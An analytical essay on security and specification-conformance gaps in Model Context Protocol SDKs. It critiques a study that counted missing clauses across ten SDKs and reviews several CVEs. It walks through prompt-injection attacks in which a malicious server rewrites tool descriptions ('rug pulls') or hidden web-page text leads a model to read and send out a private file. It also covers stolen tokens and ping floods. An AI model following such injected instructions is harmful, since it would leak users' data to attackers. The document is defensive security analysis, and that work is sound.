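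MITRE's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026), the official record of the flaw, is dated 15 July 2026. The flaw scores 7.6, the same as the December flaws, although far fewer servers can have been exposed because the transport was deprecated, FastMCP did not offer it, and developers had to build it into an application deliberately. Version 1.28.1 added the missing setting but left it off by default, so upgrading alone does not fix the flaw. Version 2 of the SDK removes the transport.

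WebSocket has never been part of the MCP specification. The Origin clause applies to Streamable HTTP, and custom transports only have to preserve MCP's message format and lifecycle. By Sun and colleagues' definition, there was no conformance gap, because the specification never required an Origin check for WebSocket. Someone checking the SDK against every clause could have found it compliant and missed a flaw with the same consequences as CVE-2025-66414.

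### One message, two readings

The fault in the Go SDK was different and involved matching the names of message fields. JSON-RPC requires these names to match exactly, so `method` and `Method` are different. The SDK used Go's standard JSON decoder, which ignores capitalization. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-27896*, the decoder also treats two unusual Unicode characters as "s" and "k", so it accepted `paramſ`, with a long s, as `params`.

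This matters when another program inspects the traffic. Suppose a company has a proxy that blocks calls to a tool for deleting files. The proxy looks for messages whose `method` is `tools/call` and checks the tool's name. An attacker calls that tool but spells the field `Method`, so the proxy finds no `method` field. If the proxy lets unrecognised messages through, it forwards the call, and a server built on the Go SDK runs the tool.

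OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), published on 26 February, gives the flaw a score of 7.0. All the harm counted in that score is to systems other than the SDK itself. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but it did so on the day of publication. Version 1.3.1 of the SDK replaced the decoder with a case-sensitive one.

This is arguably non-implementation, because the specification required exact names and the SDK did not reject inexact ones. As with a missing check, normal use could never reveal the problem. It also resembles the loss of constraints when a schema becomes SDK types, since the Go types listed the right names but the decoder accepted inexact matches.

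I still think it was an ordinary bug, because the code that matched names existed and ran on every message but matched them wrongly. The Go team's fix supports this, because it went wrong in a way that is common for bug fixes, replacing one faulty component with another. The new decoder ignored invisible null characters at the end of a field's name. According to OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj*, an attacker could include a field twice, once normally and once with a null character added to its name, and the second value would replace the first. A proxy might approve the harmless value while the SDK acted on the other. This flaw scored 8.2, higher than the original one. A search for unimplemented clauses would probably have missed both flaws, because the SDK did have code for reading field names, and finding them took a message with a misspelled name.

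## The first count of missing clauses across ten SDKs, March 2026

Each advisory covers one fault in one SDK, so advisories give little idea of how much else is missing. Yang and colleagues tried to find out by looking for the code that implements each clause of the specification. Their March 2026 paper covers ten official SDKs: Python, TypeScript, Go, Kotlin, Swift, Java, C#, Ruby, Rust and PHP. Checking 275 clauses in each SDK gave 2,750 cases, and their tool reported the clause missing in 1,270 of them, or 46%.

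The total is fairly reliable. Yang and colleagues also blame the omissions on the design of MCP, but their own table is evidence against that.

### The compatibility thesis

The paper traces the gaps to the variety of AI agents, which do different jobs, run on different companies' models and use different outside services. A protocol meant for all of them can't require much of any one, so MCP's designers made most of its rules recommendations or limited them to particular situations. SDK developers then treat those rules as optional, and developers working in different languages skip different ones. If this is right, careful programming won't remove the gaps, because they are "intrinsic to MCP's design".

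Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents. One changes its tools as it runs and needs a way to announce the changes. The other has a fixed set of tools, so it has no changes to announce. If the specification made every message about tools compulsory, the second agent's developers would have to implement messages they never needed. On this account, the designers wrote SHOULD to avoid that.

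The example doesn't show much, because the clause already applies only when the tool list changes, and only to servers that have declared `listChanged`, the capability for announcing changes. A server with fixed tools never meets those conditions, so a MUST would not have affected it. The diversity of agents is a good reason to put conditions into a rule, but it doesn't explain why the rule is still only a recommendation once those conditions are met. A rule can also be strengthened later. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the June 2025 revision raised one rule about the connection lifecycle from SHOULD to MUST.

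### What went into the 275

How optional MCP looks depends on the 78 conditional MUSTs, which Yang and colleagues count as optional to reach their figure of 78.5%. If they count as binding, the optional share drops to 50.2%. (The paper gives 49.8% at this point, which is the share of MUSTs.)

Even a single application will almost always face some of the situations these rules cover. For example, one rule in a draft of the Model Context Protocol's tools page applies to any server that supports tools, and offering tools is the main reason to write an MCP server.

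The authorization rules are a bigger problem for the classification. Model Context Protocol's June 2025 authorization page makes authorization optional, but more than forty MUSTs and MUST NOTs apply to anyone who supports it. All of them are conditional in the sense used by Yang and colleagues. If Yang and colleagues counted each one separately, this page could account for half of the 78. The "optional" part of the specification would then include the rule against sending a server an access token issued by a different authorization server, which few security engineers would consider optional.

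The paper's example of a conditional MUST, the rule about OAuth 2.0, doesn't match even the revision that Yang and colleagues counted. The June 2025 authorization page already only recommended the framework, so under the paper's scheme the rule is one of the weaker clauses. Yang and colleagues may have been paraphrasing or using an older text.

It is also unclear what counts as one clause. The June authorization page states three times that clients must name the service they want a token for. It states the matching requirement, that servers must check that a token was meant for them, at least as often. If each statement counts separately, an SDK that lacks one check is missing three or four clauses. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they merged duplicates.

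Some clauses also cover things an SDK doesn't do. The authorization page requires authorization servers to replace certain long-lived tokens regularly, but the authorization server may belong to a separate company. The draft tools page recommends that applications show users which tools the model can reach and ask for confirmation before an operation, but an SDK is a library and has no user interface of its own. If the 275 include clauses like these, most SDKs would fail them whatever their developers did, and the total would overstate the amount of neglected work. The paper doesn't list all the clauses, so readers can't tell how many are of this kind.

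### From a clause to a verdict

Checking 2,750 cases by hand would take a very long time, and the ten SDKs have little code structure in common. Yang and colleagues got around this by noticing that most clauses have the same form: under a certain condition, do a certain thing. In code, that usually becomes a function call inside an `if`, a loop or a similar construct. Their tool works as follows:

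1. A parser for each language turns the SDK's source files into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code.
2. From the trees, the tool extracts two lists. One contains every function that the SDK defines, and the other every function call, with the condition around it. The entries have the same fields in all ten languages.
3. For each clause, a language model suggests search terms based on what the clause means, and the tool looks them up in both lists.
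4. The model reads only the matching pieces of source code, decides whether they satisfy the clause, and gives a score for its confidence.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the model suggests new terms and the search repeats, adding to the code already found. After a fixed number of rounds without success, the model gets the whole codebase.

Yang and colleagues considered two simpler designs. A conventional analyser would need a separate pattern for each way of writing each clause in each language. A language model that read the entire codebase from the start might hallucinate, and its reasoning would be hard to check. With the lists, each verdict comes with a short record of the code behind it.

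The method is better at finding code than at confirming its absence. If a function has an unexpected name, the search may miss it, and the verdict will be "missing" unless a later round finds it. The lists also record only the condition immediately around a call, but an SDK may make the relevant check earlier, in a different function. Sun and colleagues caught a mistake of this kind by running a real session, but Yang and colleagues' count comes from reading code alone.

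The confidence score is the model's rating of its own answer, so the search stops if the model gives a wrong answer a high score. Yang and colleagues don't name the model in the paper or give the confidence threshold or the maximum number of rounds. They plan to release the tool. Until then, other researchers can repeat the approach but can't reproduce the count.

### The tool-list notice in Python and TypeScript

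The clause about announcing changes to the tool list illustrates the method. In both the TypeScript and Python SDKs, the search finds a function that sends this notice, though under different names. The list of calls for TypeScript includes a call to that function in the code that handles updates to a registered tool, so the model marks the clause as implemented. The Python list has no such call, so the model marks the clause as missing.

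Both verdicts describe the code correctly, but the Python SDK may not have failed to implement anything. The clause applies only to servers that have declared `listChanged`, and Yang and colleagues don't report whether the Python SDK declared it. A developer could also comply by calling the existing function.

The SDK's maintainers now document that arrangement. In Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, part of the guide to version 2 of the Python SDK, an example calls `add_tool` and then `notify_tools_changed()`. Model Context Protocol's Ruby documentation also describes a method that developers call manually. By contrast, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, the TypeScript SDK still declares `listChanged` automatically and sends the notice whenever a developer registers, changes or removes a tool. A tool that looks for calls inside the SDK would probably flag Python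 again.

It can also err in the other direction, because a call in the code doesn't guarantee that the notice arrives. Large services often run several copies of a server and spread their users among them. With the default settings of the new Python SDK, a notice from one copy can't reach a client connected to another, even though the call succeeds.

### Results for the ten SDKs

The table gives the number of clauses that the tool flagged as missing in each SDK, split between the unconditional MUSTs and everything else.

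| SDK | Flagged as missing | Unconditional MUSTs (of 59) | Other clauses (of 216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 | 62 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 | 62 |
| Python | 93 | 17 | 76 |
| C# | 98 | 22 | 76 |
| Java | 106 | 24 | 82 |
| Rust | 116 | 26 | 90 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 | 111 |
| Ruby | 167 | 35 | 132 |
| Swift | 170 | 35 | 135 |
| PHP | 211 | 42 | 169 |
| All ten | 1,270 | 275 | 995 |

Yang and colleagues give 1,015 as the total for the other clauses, but the rows add up to 995. Adding the 275 missing unconditional MUSTs to 995 gives the overall total of 1,270. The specification also has 275 clauses, which is a coincidence. They also give 1,588 as the total for implemented clauses, but those rows add up to 1,488.

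The table's PHP row lists 73 clauses as implemented and 211 as missing, a total of 284, but there are only 275. The paper's text gives 202 missing clauses for PHP, which would correct the row and lower the overall total to 1,261. Swift's row adds up to 274, one too few. These errors hardly affect the overall total, but there are enough of them to suggest that nobody checked the table before publication.

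Yang and colleagues point out that most of the missing clauses are optional by their definition, and conclude that SDK developers tend to follow the core rules and skip the rest. The first part is true. But most of the clauses in the specification are optional by the same definition, so most of the missing ones would be optional even if developers had left clauses out at random. The way to test the thesis is to compare rates:

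- unconditional MUSTs: 275 missing out of 590 (59 clauses in ten SDKs), or 46.6%
- all other clauses: 995 missing out of 2,160 (216 clauses in ten SDKs), or 46.1%

Across the ten SDKs, the tool flagged practically the same share of unconditional MUSTs as of other clauses, and correcting the PHP row in either column moves the two rates only about a point apart. If optional wording caused the omissions, the rate for the other clauses should be well above the rate for the MUSTs. In six of the SDKs (TypeScript, Go, Kotlin, Java, C# and Rust), the rate was higher for the unconditional MUSTs.

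The thesis could still be right in two ways. First, the tool's errors might be mostly in the unconditional MUSTs. By the paper's own error rate, about 178 of the 1,270 flags are false alarms. If all of them concerned unconditional MUSTs, the rate for those clauses would drop to about 16%. That seems very unlikely, but Yang and colleagues didn't break their error rates down by type of clause. Second, developers might implement conditional MUSTs diligently and ignore SHOULDs, a difference the paper would hide because it combines the two in one column. Even then, the high rate for unconditional MUSTs would need another explanation.

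The differences between SDKs are also hard to reconcile with the thesis. All ten teams worked from the same specification, with the same share of optional clauses, yet the tool flagged more than twice as many missing clauses in PHP, Swift and Ruby as in Go. Age may be part of the reason. The Ruby SDK was first released in May 2025, a month before the specification revision that Yang and colleagues checked it against. The amount of work put into each SDK probably matters too, though the paper has no data on it.

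### How far the flags can be trusted

To measure the tool's accuracy, Yang and colleagues took a random sample of 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses from each SDK, 400 in all. Two experts reviewed each clause, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 200 flagged clauses, 172 were missing, a precision of 86%. Of the 200 unflagged clauses, 27 were also missing. The paper doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed, or whether they knew which clauses the tool had flagged.

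The sample of 200 flags is large enough for a useful estimate of precision across the ten SDKs together, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 90%. It is too small for useful estimates of individual SDKs. Python had the lowest precision, with 13 of its 20 sampled flags correct (65%). The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 82%, so anywhere from 40 to 76 of Python's 93 flags could be real. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to "challenging corner cases" but don't describe them. They also accept that a tool built for ten languages will miss some idioms of each, and suggest adding plug-ins for individual languages later.

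Recall, the share of missing clauses that the tool found, needs a correction. Yang and colleagues calculated it directly from the samples and got an average of 87%. But they sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged clauses, and the two groups are not the same size. In TypeScript, the tool flagged 82 clauses and left 193 unflagged. Each correct flag in the sample therefore stands for about four clauses, and each overlooked omission for about ten. Weighting the pooled results by the actual totals gives

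recall = (0.86 × 1,270) / (0.86 × 1,270 + 0.135 × 1,488) ≈ 1,092 / 1,293 ≈ 84.5%

where 0.135 is the share of unflagged clauses that turned out to be missing. Doing the same for each SDK separately, and then adding up, gives about 86%. The overall figure hardly moves, but some of the individual ones do:

| SDK | Correct flags (of 20) | Overlooked omissions (of 20) | Recall in the paper | Recall after weighting | Estimated missing clauses |
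|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 18 | 2 | 90.0% | 79% | 92 |
| TypeScript | 15 | 3 | 83.3% | 68% | 90 |
| Python | 13 | 1 | 92.9% | 87% | 70 |
| C# | 17 | 2 | 89.5% | 82% | 101 |
| Java | 18 | 2 | 90.0% | 85% | 112 |
| Rust | 18 | 1 | 94.7% | 93% | 112 |
| Kotlin | 18 | 3 | 85.7% | 87% | 152 |
| Ruby | 18 | 2 | 90.0% | 93% | 161 |
| Swift | 20 | 6 | 76.9% | 84% | 201 |
| PHP | 17 | 5 | 77.3% | 91% | 198 |

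The paper calls the 13.5% a false-negative rate. That term normally means the share of missing clauses that a tool overlooks, whereas this is the share of unflagged clauses that were missing. The mix-up leads to a mistaken guarantee. Because the rate is never above 30%, Yang and colleagues conclude that the tool caught at least 70% of the omissions in every SDK. After weighting, the estimate for TypeScript is 68%. (They also credit eight SDKs with a recall of at least 85%, though their own table has seven.)

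The last column adds up to about 1,290, close to the 1,270 the tool reported. About one flag in seven is wrong, but the tool's total is still a good estimate because the false alarms and the omissions it missed nearly cancel out.

The ranking is much less reliable. Go has the fewest flags, but Python is missing the fewest clauses, an estimated 70 compared with about 90 each for Go and TypeScript. The samples are so small that even this order could easily be wrong. For example, a sample of 20 from TypeScript contained three overlooked omissions, so the whole SDK could have anywhere from 10 to about 70. The data do support the broader conclusion that Kotlin, Ruby, Swift and PHP are missing considerably more clauses than the other six SDKs.

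None of these estimates measures how many of the omissions matter for security. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 as exploitable, but the reviewers checked only whether each clause was missing.

### A cheap count of an old text

The whole analysis cost $541.87 in language model fees, or about 20 cents per verdict and $54 per SDK. Yang and colleagues estimate a cost of about 60 cents per confirmed omission, but they based this on 1,002 flags, a number that appears nowhere else in the paper and may come from an earlier run. With 1,270 flags, the cost is about 50 cents. These figures exclude the experts' time. Anyone who uses the tool will also need some expert time, because the output doesn't distinguish false alarms from real omissions.

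At that price, maintainers could afford to repeat the count for every revision, and it already needs repeating. Yang and colleagues call the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol the latest stable one, but another came out in November 2025, four months before their paper. They list October access dates for some references, so they probably did much of the work before the November revision.

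The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake and, with it, the clauses about the handshake. The changelog also lists new requirements, including standard headers on HTTP requests and a field in each tool list that specifies how long clients may treat the list as fresh. Clients can use that field to decide when to fetch the list again, so they depend less on the notice that the Python SDK never sent automatically.

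The Python SDK's 93 flags date from before version 2 became the default. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK*, new installations now get version 2, and version 1 receives only critical bug fixes and security patches. Many of the flags may still apply to applications that stay on version 1, because most of the missing recommendations would not qualify as critical.

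## Whether a missing clause gives an attacker anything

Yang and colleagues argue that a missing clause is usually a security risk as well as an incomplete feature. Each clause limits what one side of the connection may send or when. They reason that if an SDK leaves a clause out, an attacker gains control over a message's content, timing, or both. On this basis, they consider 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions their tool flagged to be exploitable.

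The argument works when the party under attack has omitted a check, but it mostly fails when the omission is on the attacker's side of the connection, as in the paper's leading example.

### Payload, timing or both

In the scheme that Yang and colleagues use, the action in a clause fixes a message's content, which they call its payload, and the condition fixes its timing. This gives three "attack modalities":

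- **Payload only.** The attacker can't choose when a message goes out but can choose what is in it.
- **Timing only.** Other code still protects the content, but the attacker decides when or how often to send the message, for example to overload the receiver.
- **Payload and timing.** The attacker can send malicious content to the language model at any moment.

Any other omission counts as a normal bug. An advantage of this scheme is that it needs no list of known attacks. Most security scanners for MCP look for familiar patterns, such as instructions hidden in a tool's description, and can miss new attacks.

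A language model applies the scheme to each clause. It identifies the sender, the message and when the sender should send it, then classifies the clause as restricting the payload or the timing. Finally, it infers what the sender could do without that restriction.

This filter rejected only five omissions: two in C# and one each in TypeScript, Rust and PHP. The 99.6% pass rate is not very informative about the omissions, because nearly every rule in a communication protocol concerns the content or timing of a message. For example, the November 2025 tools page of the Model Context Protocol recommends that a tool returning structured data also return the same data as text for older clients. A malicious server gains nothing by leaving out the second copy, but the omission would probably pass the filter because the rule concerns a message's content.

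Yang and colleagues didn't measure the filter's accuracy. Even if all five rejected flags were among the estimated 178 false alarms, about 173 of the "exploitable" omissions would concern clauses the SDK did implement. The filter could hardly have caught these, since it relies on the meaning of the clause.

A more useful test is what an attacker can do when the clause is missing that they couldn't do if the SDK implemented it. The answer differs considerably across the paper's three reported cases.

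### Tool lists that change without notice

The main example assumes that the attacker runs the MCP server or has compromised it, while the client and the language model belong to the victim. Yang and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that many servers come from public collections of varying quality, whereas clients usually come from the companies that provide the models. The attack goes as follows:

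1. The user connects to a server whose tools look harmless.
2. The server rewrites a tool's description to include instructions for the model.
3. The Python SDK updates its list of tools in memory but doesn't notify the client.
4. The client calls the tool, and the server returns the new description, which enters the model's context.
5. The model follows the instructions, and nothing has told the user that the tool changed.

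The paper calls this "silent prompt injection", where prompt injection means supplying text that a model will treat as instructions. The change itself is commonly called a "rug pull", which HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* describes as changing a remote server's tools or descriptions after the user has approved them. The danger is real, but the missing notice adds very little to it.

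An attacker who runs a server can withhold the notice regardless of the SDK. The TypeScript SDK sends it automatically, but the attacker can delete that call or write the server without an SDK. The attacker also controls the payload from the start, because whoever runs the server writes the description. Yang and colleagues classify the clause as a restraint on timing, but they attribute the attacker's control of both timing and payload to its absence.

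Step 4 is also wrong about the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol tools page, descriptions arrive in the reply to `tools/list`, while the reply to `tools/call` contains the tool's result. A client therefore gets a tool's new description only when it requests the list again, not when it calls the tool again. In the page's diagram, the notice prompts that request.

If a client refreshes its tool list only after a change notice, it won't receive a malicious description until the server sends that notice, so an attacker would want the notice sent. The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes an attack of this sort, in which someone with a stolen session ID causes a server to send a change notice. The client can then end up with tools that its user didn't know were enabled.

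A malicious server can still get instructions to the model without sending a notice. Some clients may fetch the tool list at the start of every session or at regular intervals, and they would then pick up a changed description. The server can also put its instructions in an ordinary tool result, which requires no change to the tool list.

The notice also does little to warn anyone, because it contains only the name of the event and not which tool changed or how. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification (#42453)* (Sørnes and Zubiaga) describes a change to the code editor Zed that makes the client reload the tools automatically when a notice arrives. This is convenient for honest servers, but it also loads a malicious description promptly.

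Other clients have ignored the notice altogether. A user in the Cursor forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* describes a test server that starts with one tool, then adds a second and sends the notice. The second tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted. The user reports the same behaviour in Claude Code.

To detect a rug pull, a client needs to keep the descriptions the user approved and compare them with each new list. This works whether or not the server sends notices.

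A malicious server gains just as little from the missing notices for resources (data that a server offers) and prompts (reusable templates).

### Pings with no configurable rate

In the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, either the client or the server could send a ping to test the connection, and the receiver had to reply promptly with an empty result. Yang and colleagues say the Python SDK's lack of a setting for ping frequency allows a timing-only attack, in which one side sends pings repeatedly until the other runs out of resources.

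The missing setting would have let an honest developer decide how often their own program sends pings, but it wouldn't have stopped an attacker from sending them in a loop. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification recommends avoiding excessive pings, but this too is advice to the sender.

The victim needs a limit on incoming requests. A limit that ignored surplus pings would be hard to reconcile with the rule that receivers must reply promptly, so the mandatory clause is arguably more useful to the attacker than the omitted one. Even so, pings are a weak means of attack, because the reply is empty and an attacker who can send pings can usually send requests that take more work to answer.

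The maintainers labelled the report "ready for work" and "improves spec compliance", with a low priority of P3. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed ping.

### A stored token sent to the wrong server

The third case is much stronger because the Python client didn't check who had issued a stored token, so it could send a token meant for one server to another.

Suppose a user connects to an honest calendar server and a malicious weather server, and the application stores the tokens for both in one place. If the client retrieves the calendar token when it contacts the weather server, the SDK confirms that the token has not expired and attaches it to the request. The attacker can then read the user's calendar until the token expires. The calendar server can't detect the theft by checking which server the token was issued for, because it was issued for the calendar server.

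Here the attacker depends on the omission, because they can't remove a check from the victim's client. A check comparing the token's issuer with the weather server's authorization server could have stopped the client from sending the token.

Checking a token's issuer wouldn't always stop a client from sending the token to the wrong server. If a calendar server and a weather server use the same authorization server, the calendar token has the right issuer for both, so the client also has to record which server each token is for. The June 2025 Model Context Protocol rule that clients name the intended service covers only how a client obtains a token. A client can still request a token correctly and then send it to the wrong server.

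Yang and colleagues don't explain how a client would select the wrong token, so it is hard to judge how often this could happen. An application that stores each server's tokens separately would avoid the problem even without a check in the SDK.

They classify their most convincing case as payload-only because an attacker who receives the token can send malicious requests to other servers. That is a strained description of a stolen credential. This case fits their scheme worse than the others do, because the harm comes from what the attacker learns and none of the three modalities covers disclosure.

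It is also uncertain whether the maintainers fixed the problem. They gave the report their top priority, P0, and it was closed by early 2026. But on 31 July 2026 Zuplo's *python sdk 1x*, a compatibility listing, recorded that the login code in version 1.29.0 had none of the issuer handling added in version 2. The listing covers a related check on login responses, so it doesn't prove that stored tokens remained unchecked, but it suggests that version 1 still lacked issuer handling after the report was closed.

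### Who omits the check and who attacks

A rule restrains an attacker only if another party enforces it. The table sorts the cases by which side lacks the required behaviour and which side the attacker controls. It includes the missing Origin checks behind the first SDK advisories, where a web page imitates a client, and one more example from MCP's security guidance.

| | Attacker controls the server | Attacker controls or imitates the client |
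|---|---|---|
| **Server omits the behaviour** | Notices of changed tools, resources and prompts; a setting for the server's ping rate. *Little gained.* | Origin checks on local servers. *Protection lost.* |
| **Client omits the behaviour** | Issuer checks on stored tokens; checks on login addresses. *Protection lost.* | A setting for the client's ping rate. *Little gained.* |

The login-address rule shows why client-side omissions deserve more attention under the paper's own threat model. During login, a server can supply the address that the client should open. The Model Context Protocol security guidance requires clients to accept only web addresses, because an address beginning with `javascript:` can contain a program. Without this check, a client that passes such an address to a browser function may run a malicious server's code.

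Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both clients and servers can omit clauses, and they analyze the clauses for each. But they don't say how many of the 1,265 omissions involve client clauses and how many involve server clauses, so the total doesn't show how many help a malicious server.

The table also casts doubt on their advice that application developers treat a server as potentially malicious if it uses the Python SDK and needs to change its tools while running. The choice of SDK is poor evidence of intent, because an honest developer may use Python for ordinary reasons and an attacker can build on the TypeScript SDK and remove the notice.

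### When honest servers go silent

A better argument for the notices than the paper's involves servers with honest operators. Suppose a server loads its tool descriptions from a database, and an attacker can edit the database but not the server's program. If the SDK announces every change automatically, the attacker can't suppress the notice. The Python SDK sends a notice only if the server's developer has added the call. Without that call, clients lose a notice that the attacker couldn't have blocked.

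A missing change notice can also prolong an attack. If the operator discovers the altered tool description and restores the original, a client that waits for notices will keep the bad version until it fetches the tool list for some other reason. Less dramatically, a client may keep offering a tool that the server has withdrawn for safety reasons.

If every honest server announced changes to its tools, a client could also treat an unannounced change as a sign of tampering. But the Python and Ruby SDKs both leave it to the developer to send the notice, and many honest servers change their tools silently. An alarm for silent changes would therefore go off too often for users to take it seriously.

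These arguments support sending automatic notices, but they don't show that the original attack would work. They all depend on clients acting on the notices, and the last also depends on clients comparing old and new descriptions. The user would get no warning from a client that ignores the notice, or from one that just reloads automatically, as Zed does.

The July 2026 revision further weakens the argument from silence. Under the current Model Context Protocol tools page, servers should send tool-list notices only to clients that have subscribed to them, so a client that never subscribes should receive none, even from a fully compliant server. The server also now sets a freshness period for each list, which is five minutes in the page's example. A malicious server could set a short period, and a client that refreshes its list on expiry would soon fetch the altered description without needing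 a notice.

### What the 26 reports confirm

Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports to maintainers, who acknowledged 20:

| Channel | Submitted | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | 1 |

Maintainers marked the other five Python reports as duplicates of planned work on conformance testing. They didn't reject these reports, so the 77% acknowledgement rate may understate how many of the reports were correct.

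The outcome of the 26 reports can't be extended to the other 1,239 findings, however. The paper's abstract says the reports were randomly sampled, but a later passage describes a small, manually written subset sent to one SDK developer who also maintained the wider project. The numbers fit the second description. Python accounted for 93 of the 1,265 findings, so a random sample of 26 would contain about two from Python, but 20 of the reports were in the Python SDK's tracker alone.

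The larger problem is that the maintainers had no attack to assess. The SDK trackers are public, so Yang and colleagues responsibly removed the exploitation methods from the reports they filed there and presented each problem as a missing implementation. A "ready for work" label therefore confirms only that the SDK lacked something worth adding.

Five Python reports received high priority, three of them P0 and two P1. These labels show what the maintainers wanted to fix first, for whatever reason, and don't measure security. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/python-sdk issues and pull requests*, an index of the SDK's tracker, shows the P0 label on both the stored-token report and a report about a server that returned error 400 instead of 404 for an unknown session. Another P0 issue was about a client that hung when starting a session.

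The priorities at least agree with the table. Maintainers had seen no exploits, but they still ranked missing credential checks well above a missing setting for pings. The stored-token report got P0, the index lists two other "Implementation Gap" reports about authorization at P1, and the ping report got P3.

The three private reports are potentially better evidence, because the paper doesn't say they were redacted. They appear to cover the notices for tools, resources and prompts. The security team confirmed all three, but its reply on the tool notice was "We agree that servers should declare this as a best practice." That is reasonable advice for making honest servers' notices more reliable, but it would be an odd response to a vulnerability that malicious servers can exploit, since they have no reason to follow it.

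Yang and colleagues built a test environment with their own malicious agents and victim accounts, but they withhold the exploitation details and give no success rates. They also don't report a direct test of whether missing notices help an attacker. Such a test would run the same malicious server on two SDKs, one that sends notices and one that doesn't, against several real clients. If the attack worked equally well on both, the missing notices would have contributed nothing.

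### The trust model in MCP's security policy

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly distinguishes a missing behaviour from a vulnerability. It counts authentication bypasses, token leakage, session hijacking and access to other customers' data as vulnerabilities when they result from flaws in the specification or an official SDK. The stored-token case fits this list if an attacker can make a client send the wrong token.

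For stdio, where the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, the policy assumes no protection between the two because a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Such a server can normally read the user's files directly, without tricking a language model into doing it. Whoever deploys the server with reduced privileges is responsible for keeping it isolated.

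Under the policy, reports in which one stdio program can only crash, hang or exhaust the other's resources are therefore out of scope and should be filed as ordinary issues. A ping flood over stdio is clearly excluded, but the same flood could be in scope if an attacker can reach the affected SDK code over a remote transport.

Remote servers are the harder case for silent tool changes. They can't run programs on the user's machine just because a client connects to them, so misleading the model may be their best way to get the user's data. The policy's summary doesn't list a server's changes to its own tool descriptions among the vulnerabilities, though it refers readers to a longer document for the full trust model.

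The Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group is developing a shared threat model and working out how servers should prove their identity before clients use them. Proof of identity would help against impostors, but a correctly identified server can still change its tools after the user has approved them. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists "implicit trust relationships", in which one agent accepts another's output without checking it, among the risks of MCP. It warns against treating these risks as isolated problems to patch at the interface or endpoint level. Even if an SDK sent every recommended notice, the client would still have to decide whether to trust a tool's new description.

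## Rules the specification lacked, and the revision of July 2026

Suppose a user asks an AI application to summarize a web page. The application uses one MCP server to fetch pages and another to convert files to plain text. The page contains hidden instructions, which enter the model's context. The model follows them, has the second server read a private file, and sends the contents to the attacker through the first. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, take this case from the security company Snyk and point out that no message in it is malformed. An SDK that enforced every rule about the form and order of messages would not have stopped the attack.

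Maloyan and Namiot (2026) attribute three such weaknesses to the design of MCP itself. Servers can claim any permissions without proof, they can send the host's model prompts whose origin is not authenticated, and trust in one server spreads to others on the same host. Because these flaws are in the specification, counting omitted clauses can't reveal them.

### From protocol text to a counterexample

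An investigator who looks for missing rules needs some standard other than the specification. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, a preprint from March, supply 11 security principles of their own. One is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. They ask whether MCP and four other agent protocols guarantee each principle, using the following method:

1. The researchers collect a protocol's documents and extract the clauses that affect behaviour, safety or trust. They record whom each clause binds, how strong it is and whether it is ambiguous.
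2. They turn the clauses into records of who may act, under what conditions and with what effect. The records keep the protocol's own steps apart from accidents, such as an expired token, and from an attacker's actions.
3. They translate the records into TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the possible steps between them. Each security principle becomes an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state.
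4. TLC, a program known as a model checker, explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. If a state breaks an invariant, TLC returns the steps that led there. It checks each invariant in a separate run, because it stops at the first failure.
5. An adapter converts those steps into calls to a real SDK, to see whether the SDK reaches the same bad state.

One of the invariants concerns credentials:

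session_state[s] = CLOSED ⇒ credentials[s] = REVOKED

In words, once session *s* has closed, its credential must no longer work. In the later study, Zheng and colleagues used the model checker TLC to show that MCP breaks this condition even without an attacker, because the credential stays valid after the session closes. This was to be expected, since MCP only recommended limits on a token's lifetime and never required anyone to revoke it. The TLC result confirms that the bad state is reachable and provides a sequence of steps to test.

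Some of the principles are very demanding. The audit log principle requires at least as many log entries as messages in every reachable state, so a protocol fails unless it makes someone log every message. The model of MCP is also selective, using 37 clauses, whereas Yang and colleagues counted 275 in the June 2025 revision.

The preprint is inconsistent about how much Zheng and Zhang had tested. In the introduction, they report 33 specification-level violations and 42 tests on SDKs and reference servers, which they say confirmed violations in running code. In the discussion, they describe SDK testing as ongoing and withhold specific findings until they have disclosed them to the maintainers. They disclose only one, that MCP's reference SDK does not sanitize tool output. The models contained only two or three agents and two capabilities, so a principle that held in them might still fail in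 a larger system.

### Nine weaknesses in both specification and code

The June study by Zheng and colleagues reports 80 implementation tests. Of these, 18 were on the MCP SDK and 13 on the SDK for A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol through which one agent gives tasks to another. The rest covered three other protocols (33 tests), combinations of protocols (9), and MCP's reference servers (7). Some tests ran an attack, while others searched the source code to confirm that a protective mechanism was missing.

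Zheng and colleagues compared ten findings about MCP and A2A with the behaviour of the SDKs, and nine held in both specification and code. The exception was a weakness in MCP's session layer that the SDK's HTTP layer compensated for.

Nine out of ten sounds like a severe verdict on the SDKs, but it depends on where each expectation came from. Zheng and colleagues separate requirements, recommendations and expectations that they introduced themselves. The nine findings divide as follows:

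| Basis in the specification | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | Sanitize tool outputs | None |
| SHOULD | Obtain consent; log security events; limit the life of credentials | None |
| No rule | Prove that a server's declared capabilities are genuine | Limit delegation; obtain consent; keep audit logs; revoke credentials |

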